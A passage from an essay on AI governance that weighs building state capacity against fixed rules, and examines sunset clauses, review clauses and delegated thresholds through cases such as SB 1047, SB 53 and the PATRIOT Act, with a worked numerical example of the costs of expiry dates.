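In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits that officials who are given new powers may start to imagine problems that call for using them. He and Winter deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government could abuse them. One reader of the shorter version thought politics would undermine even the milder measures. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, a main regulator of technology companies, without cause. The reader doubted that such an agency could keep independent experts.

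This is a real problem because every new president inherits the capacity the last one built. But a lack of capacity doesn't stop officials from intervening. The government suspended Fable 5 by stretching an export-control law. A better-staffed testing office might have checked how much the reported flaw mattered before anyone signed the order.

Another reader pointed out that the hard part is deciding when to use the powers. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event, but they don't say which events should count. Without an agreed trigger, people will argue after each new incident about whether it is too early to act. The July breaches, for example, could have been seen as either a reason to regulate or a useful lesson from testing.

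Building capacity also favors some views of the danger over others. CAISI mostly tests for cyber and weapons risks, so doubling its budget might produce twice as many of those tests and little work on deception. People who care about deception would still have to argue over what the office does, which is a question about the content of policy.

Some options also disappear while a government prepares. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", so that society could restrain AI development if stronger evidence showed that it should. That would probably require ways to monitor large clusters of chips, which could take years to set up. Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium on data centres and a treaty against frontier AI, and said in April 2026 that neither had a realistic chance soon. But if nobody knows what AI will be able to do, their reasoning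 seems to favour at least being able to stop its development.

### Writing rules that can change

Legislators who act early can try to limit the damage from mistakes. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the law by a set date, but the law stays in force if nobody acts on the review. A delegated threshold lets an agency change a number or definition without a new law.

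SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs shows why such thresholds need updating. Four months after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the comparison still suggests how fast a cost threshold can go out of date. Changing the one in SB 1047 would have required another bill. An earlier version had let a regulator update the definition, which left companies uncertain about whether the law would cover them. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that it never would.

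Parson also favours giving more authority to expert agencies, though he accepts that this moves power away from elected legislators. Legislators are also limited in how much they can delegate. The EU's AI Act lets officials update many details, but not its basic focus on models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one to which separate duties apply. The AI Kill Switch Act would raise the same question.

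Review clauses are gentler because they prompt lawmakers to update a law without forcing them to. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The yearly review makes an outdated definition harder to overlook, but a legislature that is busy or under pressure from companies can ignore the advice.

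Drafters can also write rules that will stay relevant for longer. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that governments should ban particular AI techniques and prefers to focus on what systems can do. A rule about models that can break into hospital networks could still apply if developers changed how they train them, although somebody would have to keep the test for that capability up to date.

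### Do sunset clauses end policies?

Sunset clauses do end some policies. The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in 2004 after ten years, and Congress never renewed it. In Texas, most state agencies expire unless the legislature renews them about every twelve years. Since the late 1970s, the legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged others.

But legislators often renew a temporary policy or make it permanent. The PATRIOT Act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Congress also made most of President George W. Bush's temporary tax cuts permanent. Even when legislators renew a policy, the expiry date can lead them to change it. In 2015, the approaching deadline for one of the surveillance powers helped critics end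 the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

A useful policy can also lapse by accident. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that let the government require security measures at plants holding dangerous chemicals. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired that month. Two years later, Congress still hadn't restored it.

These are a few well-known cases, so they can't show how often sunset clauses work. But they suggest that a law's survival depends heavily on who wants it and who can block a vote, not only on whether it does any good. That fits Ragusa's finding that Congress rarely seems to repeal laws because they work badly.

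### The price of being easy to undo

A provision that makes bad rules easier to remove, such as an expiry date, also makes good rules easier to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous period lasts six years, and that each year a good rule does 10 units of good and a bad rule does 10 units of harm. Over the whole period, a permanent good rule does 60 units of good and a permanent bad rule does 60 units of harm. Suppose instead that rules expire after three years, and the legislature renews 80% of good ones and 40% of bad ones for another three years. A good rule then does an average of 30 + 0.8 × 30 = 54 units of good, and a bad rule does an average of 30 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 units of harm.

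| Chance that the first rule is good | Value if permanent | Value if it expires after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6 |
| 75% | 30 | 30 |
| 90% | 48 | 44.4 |

With these numbers, an expiry date helps if the first rule has less than a 75% chance of being good, so sunset clauses should appeal to people who doubt that anyone can write a good AI rule yet. But the expiry date also reduces the difference between a good first rule and a bad one from 120 to 96, which makes getting the first version right worth a fifth less. More generally, protecting a law against early mistakes reduces the benefit of shaping it early.

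The result depends on whether legislators can tell good rules from bad ones when they vote on renewal. If they renewed 60% of each, an expiry date would help only if the first rule was more likely to be bad than good. The chemical-plant case is discouraging because almost the whole House wanted to keep the programme, but it lapsed.

Frequent renewals also change who influences the rules. Companies can afford to send lobbyists every three years, while a small advocacy group may have closed or moved on to another issue. But outsiders who lost the first time get another chance, with better evidence.

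Legislators can avoid some of this trade-off by choosing which provisions expire. The June draft from Trahan and Obernolte, for example, put a time limit on preemption. If Congress deadlocks and preemption expires, the states get their powers back, but if a duty to test frontier models expires, developers can stop testing. A legislature worried about losing the tests could put an expiry date on preemption and give the testing duty a review date and a threshold that officials can raise or lower.
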